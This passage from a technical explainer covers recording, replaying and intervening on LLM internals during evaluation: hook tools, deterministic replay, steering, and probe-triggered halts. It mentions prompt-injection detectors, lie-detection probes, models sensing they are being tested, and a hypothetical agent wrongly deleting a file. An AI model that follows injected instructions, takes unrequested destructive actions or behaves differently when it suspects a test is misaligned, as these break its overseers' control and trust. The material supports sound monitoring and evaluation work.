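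Yu and colleagues also tested vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, and found it unusable for live serving. At one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 on plain vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. Every hook stopped the model until its data reached the CPU, and the engine could not use its CUDA graphs.

These results describe an early version. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rewritten plug-in that keeps the CUDA graphs by default. It reserves a fixed area of memory for each layer and makes the copying part of the graph, much as DMI-Lib does. Ordinary PyTorch hooks are still available, but only in eager mode. The developers write that the overhead in decode is now small, but they give no figures. A large improvement is likely, because the redesign removes one of the two causes that Yu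 and colleagues identified. The developers still advise users to hook as few values as possible.

nnsight has changed too. Its developers released version 0.8.4 in November 2026, and it includes a wrapper for vLLM, whereas Yu and colleagues compared it with DMI-Lib on Hugging Face. The vLLM-Lens developers found that an earlier release, 0.6.3, took 10.6 times as long as their own tool when both ran on vLLM. They also tried a development version with a fix, which matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The large gaps in the published comparisons are therefore partly out of date. nnsight remains the most flexible of these tools, because a researcher can write code that reads a value, uses it in a calculation, and reads another value further on, all in the same run.

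### Getting at attention without the matrix

The fast tools can't copy attention patterns from a fused kernel, but they can compute parts of them. For example, Ko and colleagues describe a detector for prompt injection, an attack in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. The detector depends on 41 attention heads in an IBM model with 8 billion parameters. vLLM Hook saves the keys and the last token's query for these heads, and a separate program calculates the last token's attention to the original instructions. This takes very little data for one token and a few dozen heads.

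Glassbox, from Red Hat's AI safety team, computes summaries of attention while the model runs. The team describes it in a draft post, dated March 2026, for the vLLM project's blog. The post was not in *All Posts*, the blog's list of articles, as of early December, so the project has apparently not published it.

The method relies on a property of matrix multiplication. Let Q and K be the matrices of queries and keys for one head, with one row per token. The scores before softmax form the matrix S = QKᵀ, which has a row and a column for every token. To multiply S by a vector v, a program doesn't need S itself:

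S·v = Q·(Kᵀ·v)

With 100,000 tokens and vectors of length 128, S would have 10 billion entries. The right-hand side needs only 2 × 100,000 × 128 = 25.6 million multiplications. By repeating this calculation with different vectors, Glassbox estimates the largest singular values of S, which measure the strength of its main patterns. If the largest value is many times the next, a single pattern dominates that head.

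This shortcut doesn't work after softmax, because softmax changes each entry separately. Glassbox therefore uses a modified fused kernel that puts test vectors in place of the values. In the earlier three-token example, replacing the values 10, 20 and 40 with 1, 0 and 0 would give a total of 1 and a result of 1/8, which is the first token's attention weight. Other test vectors would give the other weights, which the kernel doesn't normally expose.

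In a short demonstration on the very small model OPT-125M, the ratio between the two largest singular values stayed at 12 to 14 for one head in layer 1 while the model generated text. For a head in layer 3, it fell from 12 to 5, which the team interprets as attention spreading out as the text became more varied. Glassbox can limit such measurements to chosen heads and to intervals such as every 32 steps. The team has not yet measured the overhead, which may be considerable because the serving example runs in eager mode. Such summaries also discard most of the information, so an evaluator can't later use the singular values to find out which earlier token a head attended to.

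### Recording from very large models

Most of these measurements come from models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Larger models need several GPUs and often several machines, and some research tools cannot run them at all. vLLM-Lens can run them, and its developers used 16 H100 GPUs to apply three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. This took 4 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with just under two minutes for the same evaluation on Gemma 3 27B with two GPUs.

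Recording is much easier when the evaluator wants only one value, as Goodfire's work with Kimi K2 Thinking shows. The company modified SGLang to copy the residual stream at a single layer. It placed the hook right after the exchange between GPUs that follows the MLP, so it had no fragments to reassemble. Because it ran existing text through prefill and skipped decode, it didn't need CUDA graphs.

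The rest of Goodfire's system resembles DMI-Lib. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved part of its memory, a CPU thread moves them off the GPU, and another thread sorts them into separate documents and writes them to disk. Ten machines, each processing 14,000 tokens per second, could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

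The recording used about 200 MB/s per machine, less than a thousandth of the available PCIe bandwidth. Storage would have been the main difficulty in recording all 61 layers, because the 3 billion tokens would have filled about 2,600 TB before compression. Goodfire doesn't give the speed without recording, so the overhead on a model of this size is unknown.

Desai and colleagues recorded three vectors at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B while it generated text on four GPUs. They report about 20 tokens per second for runs of up to 2,500 tokens. They keep the vectors until the run ends before calculating which words each layer's vector points towards, so the extra calculations don't interrupt generation. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, they found their method up to 41 times faster than an existing tool. However, that tool is a weak baseline, because it ran the model again for each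 layer and generated 0.6 tokens per second. The comparison also doesn't show how fast the model runs without recording.

The paper's exact speeds may be unreliable. One table caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. The text gives 75 seconds for a run of 1,500 tokens, while a table gives 61. The paper also reports almost the same speed for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, although the smaller one has far fewer weights to read for each token. Something other than the model itself probably limited the smaller one's speed. The paper is better evidence that every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model can be recorded during generation than of how much this slows generation.

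### Choosing different values

Changing hooks is much quicker than recompiling a prototype, although the tools differ in how soon the evaluator has to decide.

| Tool | What it can read | How to change the selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMI-Lib | nearly any vector, and attention patterns with slower attention | switch hooks on or off before a run |
| vLLM-Lens | residual stream | name other layers in the next request |
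| vLLM's own extraction | residual stream, for prompts only | restart the server with other layers |
| vLLM Hook v1 | residual stream, queries and keys | edit a configuration file |
| Glassbox | summaries of attention | edit a configuration file |
| nnsight | any value in the model's code | edit the Python code |

With DMI-Lib, switching a hook on or off changes the sequence of GPU operations, so the engine may have to record its CUDA graphs again. Engines do this anyway when they start, which typically takes minutes.

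Recording a few values per layer now adds little enough overhead to leave on throughout an evaluation, and the evaluator can choose different values for the next run with little delay. But a new hook only records what the model does after it is added. If the evaluator in the earlier example discovers that the important value was a query in layer 30 that nobody had hooked, changing the configuration won't recover the value from step 40,000.

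## Saving the tokens and recomputing the internal values later

An evaluator can still get the missing query from step 40,000 by running the saved tokens through the model again with a new hook. An emulator recovers unrecorded signals in much the same way, but it needs a snapshot and the recorded inputs, while a language model needs only its weights and the tokens.

### One pass over the transcript

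In a causal transformer, the kind described so far, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Later tokens don't exist yet during decode, and during prefill attention gives them a weight of zero. The activations at position 40,000 are therefore the same in both cases, apart from rounding.

In the earlier example, three tokens had scores with exponentials of 1, 2 and 5, and values of 10, 20 and 40. If we assume for simplicity that all three queries give the same scores, attention in decode returns 10 at the first step, (10 + 40) / 3 = 16.67 at the second and 250 / 8 = 31.25 at the third. Prefill computes the same three results in parallel.

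*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. It feeds the prompt and output back in as one sequence, and a single pass gives the vocabulary scores and activations at every position. The pass runs no commands, so the replay doesn't delete the file a second time.

The evaluator can choose hooks after reading the transcript, look at the results, and replay with different hooks. The model chooses each token at the position before it, so the evaluator would look for the decision to write the delete command at the token just before the command.

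### What a replay costs

For each token, the model multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. For Llama 3.1 70B and an evaluation of 10 million tokens:

2 × 70 billion × 10 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take 3,500 seconds, or just under an hour.

Attention adds to this in long runs. For each earlier token, it compares a query with a key and adds in a value, which takes 4 × 8,192 operations per layer, or 2.6 million over 80 layers. In 100 runs of 100,000 tokens each, the average token has 50,000 tokens before it, so attention takes 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, almost as many as the 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the weights. Replaying all 100 runs would therefore take 1.9 GPU-hours. By the same method, replaying just the 40,000-step run would take about 20 seconds, compared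 with 15 minutes to generate it at 44 tokens per second.

Real systems may not reach 400 trillion operations per second. Goodfire's prefill run on Kimi K2 Thinking processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. The model uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so each GPU performed about 112 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the Llama replay would take nearly seven GPU-hours. But Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, and these tend to use GPUs less efficiently than dense models (those without experts), so the Llama replay would probably take between two and seven GPU-hours.

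Replaying is also faster than generating the text again. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. In a less optimized setup, *PRISM* (2026) timed one pass over 26,341 tokens of known answers at 8.9 seconds, while generating 53,457 tokens for the same 256 prompts took 556.7 seconds. The pass was about 31 times faster per token, but the engine was generating only four answers at a time, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity.

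Saving activations during generation can take much longer than this. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) recorded hidden states during decoding, which slowed generation substantially. Generation and recording took several weeks to months and produced about 3 TB. The study could have generated the text on a fast engine and recorded the hidden states in a separate prefill pass.

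### Saving some of the layers

An evaluator can also save the residual stream every few layers and recompute the layers in between. To get a token's query in layer 45, the program loads the residual streams that entered layer 41 for that token and all earlier ones, then runs only layers 41 to 45. The table gives the storage needed for 10 million tokens of Llama 3.1 70B and the time one GPU, running at 400 trillion operations per second, takes to recompute all the layers between two saved ones.

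| Residual stream saved | Storage | Time to recompute one stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At every layer | 13 TB | 1.4 minutes |
| Every 4 layers | 3.3 TB | 6 minutes |
| Every 10 layers | 1.3 TB | 14 minutes |
| Every 20 layers | 0.7 TB | 28 minutes |
| Never (tokens only) | 40 MB | 113 minutes |

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking models that run on many people's computers. Each verifier receives the vectors entering its own group of layers and runs a prefill over the whole sequence through only those layers.

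Partial storage saves less than two GPU-hours here, so few evaluators would buy a terabyte of disk for the time alone. A better reason to store some of the vectors is that they come from the original run. A replay that starts from them can drift from the original over at most ten layers instead of 80, and the evaluator can check its results against the next saved vector.

### Rounding

The replay performs the same mathematics as the original run, but it doesn't always give the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in 32 bits, so the real differences are much smaller.

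Identical requests get different rounding mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025. A kernel divides a long sum into pieces to keep the GPU busy, and the best way to divide it depends on the batch size, which changes with how many other people are using the server. The user can't control this. Many engineers had blamed GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, but that explanation was mostly wrong. A typical pass through a model contains no additions whose order depends on thread timing, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes the company's post. In the company's test, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs, even though the sampler always took the most likely token.

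Prefill and decode also split their sums differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that prefills 100 tokens and decodes 50, where attention groups the keys differently than it would in a prefill of all 150. Replaying the request as a single prefill therefore changes the rounding, even on an otherwise empty server.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often this happens. They generated a response with Llama 3.1 8B, fed the same text to a separate engine as a prompt, and compared the vocabulary scores bit for bit. With vLLM's default settings, only 53 of 384 comparisons matched exactly.

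The mismatches are usually tiny. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared a cache kept from live generation with one rebuilt by prefill, on 200 problems in bfloat16. The two caches never matched exactly, but the most likely next token was the same every time. When the model continued from each cache, the texts diverged after a median of 88 tokens. The model solved 93 problems with one cache and 95 with the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, the texts never diverged.

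The errors may not average out over repeated replays, though. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared generation with and without a KV cache in 16-bit arithmetic and found the same differences every time on the same hardware. Copying the residual stream from one run into the other removed less than 1% of the divergence, and the paper attributes the divergence to the cache itself. An evaluator who needs the original numbers at one step should therefore save the original cache and run that step from it.

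Small errors do little harm as long as the evaluator replays the saved tokens and doesn't let the model generate them again. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the score of one token at step 280 changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token in first place and changed the rest of the text. With ordinary batching, only 53% of the generated sequences in the paper stayed the same when the other requests in the batch changed. Among 188 requests that asked a model to call a function, two produced a different call. In a replay of fixed tokens, the same error would change the score at step 280, but step 281 would still receive the original token.

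*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) gives further evidence for fixing the tokens. It compared the activations of paired runs that differed only in numerical details. By the 20th generated token, the differences fell into two clusters. Of these differences, 74% were below about 0.03 on the paper's distance measure and 24% were between about 0.3 and 3, with almost none in between. The larger differences presumably came from pairs whose runs had already generated different tokens. The paper also tested activation probes, small classifiers that read properties from activations, and attributes the changes in their performance at these positions to the different text.

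Internal values are harder to recompute for models with linear attention. Gated DeltaNet, one form of it, processes a prompt in chunks but generates token by token. According to *ParaTTT* (2026), the two methods compute the same function, but because of rounding in bfloat16 they agree on the most likely token only 99.0% to 99.3% of the time. The mismatch in ParaTTT's own architecture is more than rounding, because its prefill only approximates the token-by-token calculation and drifts away from it on long texts. An evaluator inspecting a model like that has to replay the steps one at a time.

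### Experts that change places

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can send a token to a different expert. If the router picks eight experts and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can swap them. The layer then uses different weights, and its output can change by far more than the error that caused the swap.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran identical text through vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. It compared the log probabilities that the two gave to the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. A difference of 0.5 means one probability is about 1.6 times the other.

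| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The dense model's errors are small and bounded, as rounding errors should be. The largest error in the mixture-of-experts model is a factor of about 35,000. The two programs used the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Even at those positions, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.240, three times that of the dense model, possibly because earlier tokens had gone to different experts and their keys and values affected later tokens.

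Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, found the same problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated text with SGLang and processed it again with Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the router's decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Each team used different programs for generation and replay, so a replay on the engine that generated the text would probably match more closely.

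Ma and colleagues addressed this by saving the router's choices during generation and imposing them in the second run. This halved the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model. Tokens with large discrepancies became a tenth as common. Some rounding error remains because the second run still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets.

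The record of these choices is small compared with the activations. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system that saves the choices throughout multi-turn conversations, uses one 32-bit number per chosen expert. For Kimi K2, this takes 61 layers × 8 experts × 4 bytes = 1,952 bytes per token, or 20 GB for 10 million tokens, compared with 8.7 TB for the residual stream. Miles's developers describe the record as burdensome to carry, but they move it constantly during training. The record seems well worth saving when evaluating mixture-of-experts models.

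Some engines also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a token's experts can then depend on what other users have sent. Even a perfectly precise replay could not recover that choice of experts from the transcript alone.

### When the replay is a different computation

Other differences come from settings or inputs the evaluator failed to reproduce. For example, engines often store the KV cache in 8 bits to save memory. If the replay uses 16 bits, attention reads slightly different keys and values at every step. This is strictly a different computation, but the effect is small. Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of output to distinguish an 8-bit cache from ordinary noise, compared with 100 to 500 for a model with weights reduced to 4 bits.

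Some engines also use 8 bits for activations, with one scale for the whole array. Xin and colleagues note that this scale covers the whole batch, so a large number in one user's request can change the rounding in other users' requests. An evaluator can avoid this by using a separate scale for each token, or a scale fixed in advance.

Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream during a run to change the model's behavior, has a larger effect. If the first run used steering in layer 20 and the replay doesn't, every activation from that layer on comes from a different computation, and no one could tell from the transcript.

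For agents on long tasks, the most common problem is probably that the log doesn't match what the model saw. Software around the model may drop old file contents, replace them with a summary, or add instructions that the log leaves out. If it removed 10,000 tokens before step 40,000 but the log still has them, the replay would let the model attend to text that it could not see at the time. Even when the saved text looks complete, software may split it into different tokens the second time, so the evaluator should save the exact token IDs that the engine received in each call.

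Even that isn't enough if an engine discards part of the KV cache during a run and keeps the rest. The engine computed the remaining keys and values while the discarded tokens were still in the context, so replaying only the remaining text gives different ones. The evaluator needs a record of what the engine discarded and when.

| Difference from the original run | Effect | What to save or match |
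| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size, prefill in place of decode | small noise | the original cache, if exact values matter |
| Linear attention processed in chunks | noise, somewhat larger | checkpoints of the fixed-size block |
| Expert routing | noise that can become a different computation | the chosen experts |
| 8-bit cache | different computation, small effect | the cache's number format |
| Steering | different computation | the vector, its strength, and the layers and steps |
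| Trimmed or hidden context | different computation, often a large effect | token numbers for every call, and any discarded cache entries |

### Making the replay exact

An evaluator who runs the model can remove most of the rounding differences beforehand. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the kernels gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%.

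SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster attention kernels. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The developers also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass, a 6,000-token prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the next prompt, and the normal mode would use all of it. The deterministic mode stops at 2,048 because its attention kernel sums over keys in blocks of that size, and splitting a block would change the sum.

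The slowdown can be much worse on a busy server. Xin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs and found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as normal, and vLLM's equivalent took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from servers that were falling behind on their queue, so an evaluator who controls the load should see a smaller slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, with this approach, one request for deterministic output also forces the whole batch onto slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its example. LLM-42 instead lets the engine run normally, recomputes recent tokens in a fixed arrangement, and goes back if they differ.

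A deterministic mode can pass tests with different batches and still fail when prefill replaces decode, which is the case that matters for a replay. Qin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode with one attention kernel matched all 296 batch comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B but only 3 of 384 comparisons between decode and prefill. With another kernel it matched all 384, as did vLLM's mode. On Gemma 3 4B, none of the deterministic modes passed, and the best matched 192 of 384. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode a beta and doesn't list Gemma 3 among the tested models. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed every test, but it is slower than the default engines.

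A large model can be replayed exactly with a modest loss of speed. Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the engine's fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing among them according to the batch. The team generated 512 responses with Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs, using random sampling from a saved seed. All 512 were bit-for-bit identical in different batches, and the probabilities also matched when the team processed the finished text again. Throughput was 13% lower than normal. The match holds only on the same type and number of GPUs with the same settings, so the evaluator has to keep that setup for as long as anyone may want a replay.

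BlockLock has even less overhead, adding under 1% to the running time of ordinary PyTorch batching, but it suits a different purpose. It makes results repeatable by giving a request the same batch shape every time. A prefill replay changes that shape, so an evaluator would have to repeat the original prefill and decode steps to get the same bits.

### Checking a replay

Without a deterministic mode, the evaluator needs something from the original run to compare with the replay. The simplest option is the log-probability the model gave each token it chose. Engines can return these values during generation, and at 4 bytes per token they take no more space than the tokens. On a dense model, the original and replayed values should nearly always agree to within a few tenths. If they agree up to step 30,000 and then diverge sharply, the context probably changed at that step. Small but consistent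 differences throughout the run suggest that the replay used the wrong number format.

Karvonen and colleagues' main method uses the tokens and the sampler's seed. Many engines sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. A replay with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so it should choose the same token. If it doesn't, the gap between the two tokens' totals shows how serious the disagreement is. If the replay gives token A a total of 5.30 and token B 5.25, and the transcript has B, the gap of 0.05 could easily be rounding. If the transcript instead has a token with a total of 2.10, the gap is 3.20, and something else is probably wrong. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

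Without the seed, the evaluator can check how probable the saved tokens are on average, but this can take five to ten times as many tokens. A company could also easily pass this check with a cheaper version of the model by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right. This matters when a developer supplies the transcripts for an outside evaluation.

Comparing saved activations is a more sensitive test. Karvonen and colleagues multiply an activation vector by a random matrix, which reduces it to between 2 and 32 numbers, and save the result. The replay does the same with its own vector, and the evaluator measures the distance between the two results. This detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. For an 8-bit cache, it needed about four tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The evaluator has to set this up before the run, but doesn't have to guess which values will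 matter later, because an error almost anywhere in the earlier layers will affect the saved vector.

A match shows that the model computes these activations from this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Someone could edit a transcript, run it through the model, and save the activations from that run. Only the token test with the seed also checks the sampling.

Karvonen and colleagues decide what counts as a match by first measuring how much known-correct runs differ across GPUs and ways of dividing the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM by about as much as an 8-bit cache did. An evaluator should therefore replay the transcript on the engine that produced it, if possible. Yu and colleagues found with DMI-Lib that new hooks can also add a little rounding.

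These averages can still hide an error at the one step the evaluator cares about. In a larger sample of 12 million tokens from the same mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the odds of about 1.1% of tokens differed between the two programs by a factor of more than 2.7. For step 40,000, the evaluator should check that token's probability and expert choices, then replay it a few times in batches of different sizes. If the activation of interest barely changes between replays, rounding is unlikely to explain it.

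## Stopping a model mid-run, changing a value and continuing

A replay shows what the model computed at step 40,000, but not which of those values led it to delete a file. To find out, the evaluator can return to that step, change one value and let the model continue, much as a chip designer forces a signal. If the model is an agent, the evaluator must also restore the files and programs it was using to their state at that step.

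### Where a model can stop

A model is easiest to stop between tokens. After each step, the engine's scheduler selects the requests for the next one, so it can stop a single request by leaving it out. Engines already do this for other reasons. For example, ATOM's scheduler can move a running request back to the waiting list when memory runs short, according to AMD's *ATOM scheduling & KV cache guide*. Requests in a batch don't exchange data, so the engine doesn't need anything like a prototype's pause buffers. The other requests continue with slightly different rounding because the batch is smaller.

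The pause commands that engines offer are less selective. vLLM's command pauses the whole engine. Depending on its settings, it aborts running requests and returns their partial text, lets them finish first, or freezes them until someone resumes the engine. Freezing everything is a problem on a shared server. In SkyRL, a training system, whenever one customer updated their model, every other customer's generation stopped. *Add pause and resume for multi-tenant lora* fixes this by aborting only the updating customer's requests, keeping the tokens generated so far, and later resubmitting them with the prompt. An evaluator could stop a single test run in the same way.

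A frozen request also continues to take up GPU memory. At step 40,000, the KV cache of Llama 3.1 70B takes up 13 GB, enough for ten other requests of 4,000 tokens each. If the evaluator wants an hour to think, it makes more sense to save the run and free the GPU.

Stopping between layers is harder. All the requests in a batch go through a layer together, so a stop at layer 30 delays them all. CUDA graphs also prevent a person or program from intervening within a decode step. But the evaluator can stop between tokens, copy the run to a separate GPU, and repeat just the next step there in eager mode, pausing after any layer. The step takes a fraction of a second to compute, and the other requests don't have to wait.

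### Saving a run and branching from it

The smallest possible save contains the tokens and the sampler's settings and random state. It takes up about 400 KB for a 100,000-token run. To resume from it, the model has to prefill all the tokens again, which takes a little over a minute for Llama 3.1 70B on one GPU at 400 trillion operations per second. Saving the KV cache as well takes 33 GB, but a fast SSD can read that in 1.2 seconds. For Kimi K3, with its compressed cache and fixed-size blocks, the same save would be under 3 GB.

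The cache also preserves the original rounding. This matters more here than in a replay because the model now generates new tokens, and a small error can change the text. Even with the original cache, a different batch can change the continuation unless the engine runs in a deterministic mode.

An evaluator can start many continuations, or branches, from one saved point, each with different random numbers. The branches can share the cache up to that point and store only the cache entries for their own new tokens. Ten branches of 1,000 tokens each from step 40,000 would need about 16 GB in total, compared with 134 GB if each had its own copy. Engines already support this sharing because agents need it. NVIDIA's *SGLang for Agentic Workloads* explains that each turn of an agent's conversation repeats everything before it, so reusing the cache is critical for a fast response.

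Branches show whether the deletion was likely or a fluke. Suppose the model deletes the file in 40 of 50 unaltered branches, and in 10 of 50 after the evaluator changes an activation. The gap is 60 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model had deleted the file in only one of the 50 unaltered branches, the evaluator would need many more branches to measure any effect. If the question is about a single token, the evaluator doesn't need branches, because the model already outputs a probability for every possible next token.

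### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

z_new = z_A + m × (z_B − z_A)

Here z_A is an attention head's output in the run under study, z_B is the same head's output in the other run, and m is 1 for the heads to replace and 0 for the rest.

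For example, suppose a tool had described the deleted file as "unused". The evaluator replays the transcript with "current" in place of "unused", keeping the number of tokens the same, and the probability that the model starts a delete command falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so the word matters. To find which part of the model carries the word's influence to the decision, the evaluator goes back to the original run and replaces the output of one head in layer 30 at the last token with its value from the edited run. The probability falls to 0.24.

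(0.80 − 0.24) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.80

Changing this one head has 80% of the effect of changing the word, so the head's output affects the decision. The evaluator could not have concluded this from seeing that the head attended to "unused". The percentages for different heads don't have to add up to 100, because two heads may carry the same information or one may compensate for another.

### Pushing a value in a chosen direction

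Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it:

h_new = h + αv

The vector v is the direction for a concept, such as "this is a test", and α sets how strongly to steer along it. The usual way to find v is to average the activations over two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. If activations had just two numbers, and averaged (2, 5) on prompts that look like tests and (2, 1) on ordinary prompts, v would be (0, 4). Steering an activation of (3, 1) with α = 0.5 would then give (3, 3).

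Steering can test whether a direction found in the activations affects what the model does. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models rarely wrote that they were being evaluated, even where a direction in their activations distinguished tests from ordinary prompts. Steering towards the test-like side of that direction made them write this more often, although the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The direction therefore has some influence on what the models write, but the result does not show that it is the usual cause of such statements.

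Steering also works on large models. Desai and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B while it was split across four GPUs, and Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking in the middle of its reasoning. Serving tools such as vLLM-Lens can apply a steering vector to one request in a batch without affecting the others.

### How this differs from forcing a signal

A chip designer knows from the source code what a register holds and which gates read it. If the designer changes a counter from 3 to 5, an instruction to add 1 then gives 6. An evaluator who changes an activation usually doesn't know whether the model will use the new value as it used the old one, or whether the change just pushes the model towards a particular answer.

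Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The team flipped this bit in the residual stream without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the team changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is very close to forcing a register, and a second model gave similar results. But the team had trained the models to keep this state and knew the rule for updating it, while an evaluator of an ordinary model would not know the rule.

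The same paper shows that ordinary steering can work quite differently. The team steered one model to put verbs in the past tense and another to translate from English to Spanish. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when each model did its task normally. When the team shortened the vectors to that typical length, they had little effect. Copying in the activation from a normal run at the steered layer alone achieved less than 2% of what copying it at all the remaining layers did. The models evidently spread the information over many layers, and steering makes up for this with a much larger change at one of them.

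The KV cache causes another difference. A forced signal affects the chip's later state only through the registers that capture it. In a model, changing one token's activations at layer 20 alters that token's keys and values in all later layers, and the altered entries stay in the cache after the evaluator removes the change. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model can sometimes recover the original information from them. An evaluator who wants to remove a fact from the model's calculation may have to patch every token that carries it.

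### Stopping when a probe fires

An emulator can run until a condition is met and then stop. An activation probe can provide a similar trigger for a language model, because it turns an activation into a score that software can compare with a threshold at each step. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a probe reads an activation just before an agent acts and estimates the probability that the agent's next action will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's reply.

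Goodfire points out that CUDA graphs make conditional hooks difficult. A simple workaround is to calculate the score at every step and have the CPU check it between tokens. The run may then stop a token or two late, but this rarely matters for an agent, because a command does nothing until the model has finished writing it and the surrounding software runs it. The evaluator can therefore still stop the deletion.

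False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a probe wrongly fires on 1% of harmless checks, and a run of 40,000 tokens includes 200 commands.

| When the software checks the probe | Checks per run | False stops per run | False stops in 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At every token | 40,000 | 400 | 100,000 |
| Before every command | 200 | 2 | 500 |

Even in the second case, if the errors are independent, only about 13% of harmless runs would finish without a false stop. To average one false stop per run while checking every token, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of 0.0025%. In practice, neighboring tokens have similar activations, so the alarms would cluster, and the evaluator could treat each cluster as one stop.

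An alarm that only saves data is much less of a burden than one that halts the run for a person to review. Saving the main vectors for 400 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B takes about 9 GB, which is trivial. If a person spends ten minutes on each of 400 halts, a single run takes 67 hours to review. It is therefore reasonable to let a sensitive probe trigger a capture but require more evidence for a halt. Like an emulator's multi-stage trigger, the software could require two conditions, halting only when the probe fires and the command would delete or send something. If 10 of the 200 commands would do so, this leaves one false halt in every ten runs.

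### The files and programs around the model

Restoring the model to step 40,000 doesn't restore a file deleted after that step. An agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and running programs. The evaluator has to return the sandbox to the same step as the model's text. Otherwise the text refers to a file that no longer exists, or the sandbox contains changes the model hasn't made yet.

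Many checkpoints in agent software save the conversation and the progress of the task but not the files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a group of these among the 12 checkpointing systems it examines. Another feature, the "replay" in LangGraph, one of the 12, reruns every model call and command after the checkpoint. An evaluator who used it to inspect a file deletion could delete the file a second time.

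The simplest solution is to make sure everything worth saving is on disk. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training programming agents, forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. It then saves the disk together with the matching conversation. Each checkpoint stores only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn, so saving one every turn is practical. To branch, the system starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets similar conditions before it discards and rebuilds a sandbox, and keeps the sandbox as it is if the agent has started something that must keep running, such as a web server.

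Restoring running programs requires copying their memory at the same moment as the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Includes running programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git worktree | 0.1 to 1 s | 0.1 to 1 s | no |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05 to 10 s | 1 to 10 s | no |
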